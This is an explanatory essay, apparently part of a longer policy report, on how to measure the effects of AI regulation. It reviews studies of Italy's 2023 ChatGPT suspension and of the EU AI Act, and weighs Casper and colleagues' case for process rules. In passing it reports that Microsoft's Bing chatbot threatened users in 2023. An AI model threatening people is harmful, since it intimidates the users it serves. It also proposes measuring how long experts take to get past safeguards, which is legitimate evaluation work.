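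Two sets of data made the study possible. The OECD's climate database supplied dated, government-checked records of 48 types of policy instrument, and a separate database supplied two decades of carbon dioxide emissions data for each country and sector. Governments and researchers could build a similar policy database for AI safety within a few years, but they have nothing comparable to the emissions data.

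The closest substitute would be to test each developer repeatedly, for example by measuring how many hours experts need to get past its safeguards. Researchers could look for sudden improvements in the results and check which laws, incidents or changes of management came just before them. With nine companies and a few years of data, only very large improvements would stand out.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

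Researchers have used some national AI rules as natural experiments. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT is well suited to this because it was sudden, lasted about four weeks and applied to one country. The Italian data protection authority blocked the chatbot at the start of April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. It lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

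*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of the coding platform GitHub. Among users affiliated with an organisation, those in Italy were about 50% less likely to release software in the first two business days, after which their release rate recovered. Other measures of output showed no significant change. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks increased.

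A year later, the same economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which has a different main result. The new paper covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain and uses different measures of output. In its results, less experienced Italian developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced developers did slightly less routine work. The reversal is a good reason not to rely on a single study, even of such a clean event.

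Other researchers measured different outcomes. *Beyond Code* (2025) examined developers' weekly activity and the skills they acquired, using France and Portugal for comparison. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that financial analysts in Italy used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. An earlier version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also reported a wider gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares.

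None of these studies measured safety, or even whether Italians' personal data became better protected, which was the authority's stated aim. They show only some of the suspension's negative effects. A study of the benefits would start with what OpenAI changed in April 2023. If OpenAI made the same changes in France, comparing Italy with France would not reveal their effect.

### Studies of the AI Act

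Research on the AI Act has also focused on economic effects. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compared AI patent applications in the EU with those of a synthetic EU made from the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. After the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, AI's share of EU patents was 3.8 percentage points higher than in the synthetic version.

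The study repeated the calculation as if each of 11 other countries had adopted the law, to see whether chance could explain the EU's result. That result ranked seventh of the 12, for a p-value of 7/12, or 0.583, so it was unremarkable. Even first place would have given 1/12, or 0.083, so no ranking could have met the usual 5% standard.

The synthetic comparison also had only one year of data after the proposal, and the Act didn't enter into force until 2024. Tomić and Dragičević add that the EU combined the Act with industrial policy, including €43 billion for computer chips, so they treat their result as the combined effect of the Act and that policy. The result doesn't show that the Act encouraged innovation, though it also doesn't support the claim that the Act suppressed it.

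*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, studied share prices around the same proposal. Companies with both a larger EU presence and faster hiring for AI jobs had higher returns, perhaps because investors expected them to cope better with the new rules. The think tank Bruegel has argued that the Act can't explain Europe's weak AI markets, partly because the Act isn't yet fully in force. The share prices are a reason to be cautious about that argument, since investors reacted when the law was still three years away.

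A student thesis by Ion illustrates the risk of comparing only two countries. It compared France and Britain and found that AI adoption by businesses was 35 percentage points lower where an AI policy existed. But this estimate would also include the effect of anything else that changed differently in the two countries over the period. It is also implausibly large, since only about a fifth of firms in the OECD's figures used AI in 2025.

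Patents, share prices and adoption rates are useful for judging what a rule costs, but they can't show whether it made AI safer or less safe. More AI patents, for example, could mean better safety technology or more dangerous systems.

### Should evidence come before rules?

Casper and colleagues think that waiting for better evidence before adopting AI rules makes that evidence harder to get, although waiting could be reasonable when the rules' effects are this hard to establish. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the failure. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

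Their argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to document risks. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule.

They list 15 process policies and record which of them seven jurisdictions had in February 2025. The table counts their entries.

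| Jurisdiction | Adopted in full | Adopted in part | Proposed, in full or in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The only policy that no government had adopted would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. The scorecard is now out of date. It also measures adoption, so the EU and South Korea got credit for duties that didn't yet apply. It is a poor guide to how much evidence a government produces. Britain has only one of the 15 policies, a public institute, but that institute has published some of the best test results available.

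Critics of early regulation emphasise the harm that mistaken rules can do. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Casper and colleagues, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand what risks AI poses beyond those of other computer systems. In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu criticises the Italian authority for acting without consultation and says regulation should always follow a careful cost-benefit analysis.

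There is some evidence of such costs. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* cites a study of 61 countries after the EU's data protection law took effect. Profits fell by an average of 8% at companies heavily exposed to European markets, and small technology companies suffered more than large ones. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements. The survey can't show whether those changes were a loss for customers or what the rules were meant to achieve.

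The critics' evidence is strongest against broad or sudden rules. Italy stopped people from using a product, which is a substantive rule by Casper and colleagues' definition, so the costs of that ban are weak evidence about the costs of a duty to report incidents. The data protection law covers companies of every size, whereas a reporting duty for frontier developers would affect a few companies, most of which have large legal departments. Bertomeu's own study also does not clearly meet his standard, because it measured costs but not benefits.

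Casper and colleagues don't measure the costs of their 15 policies either. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registering large models practically negligible. That is plausible for one form, but less plausible for 15 sets of duties in several countries. Process rules also don't automatically produce public evidence. California's incident reports, for example, are confidential.

The case for narrow process rules seems stronger, provided that governments check whether the rules produce the promised evidence. A government could collect a year of data before a reporting duty begins, publish the totals and set a date for review. If by then the duty has revealed nothing that companies weren't already disclosing, the main argument for it will have failed, and the government should change or repeal it.
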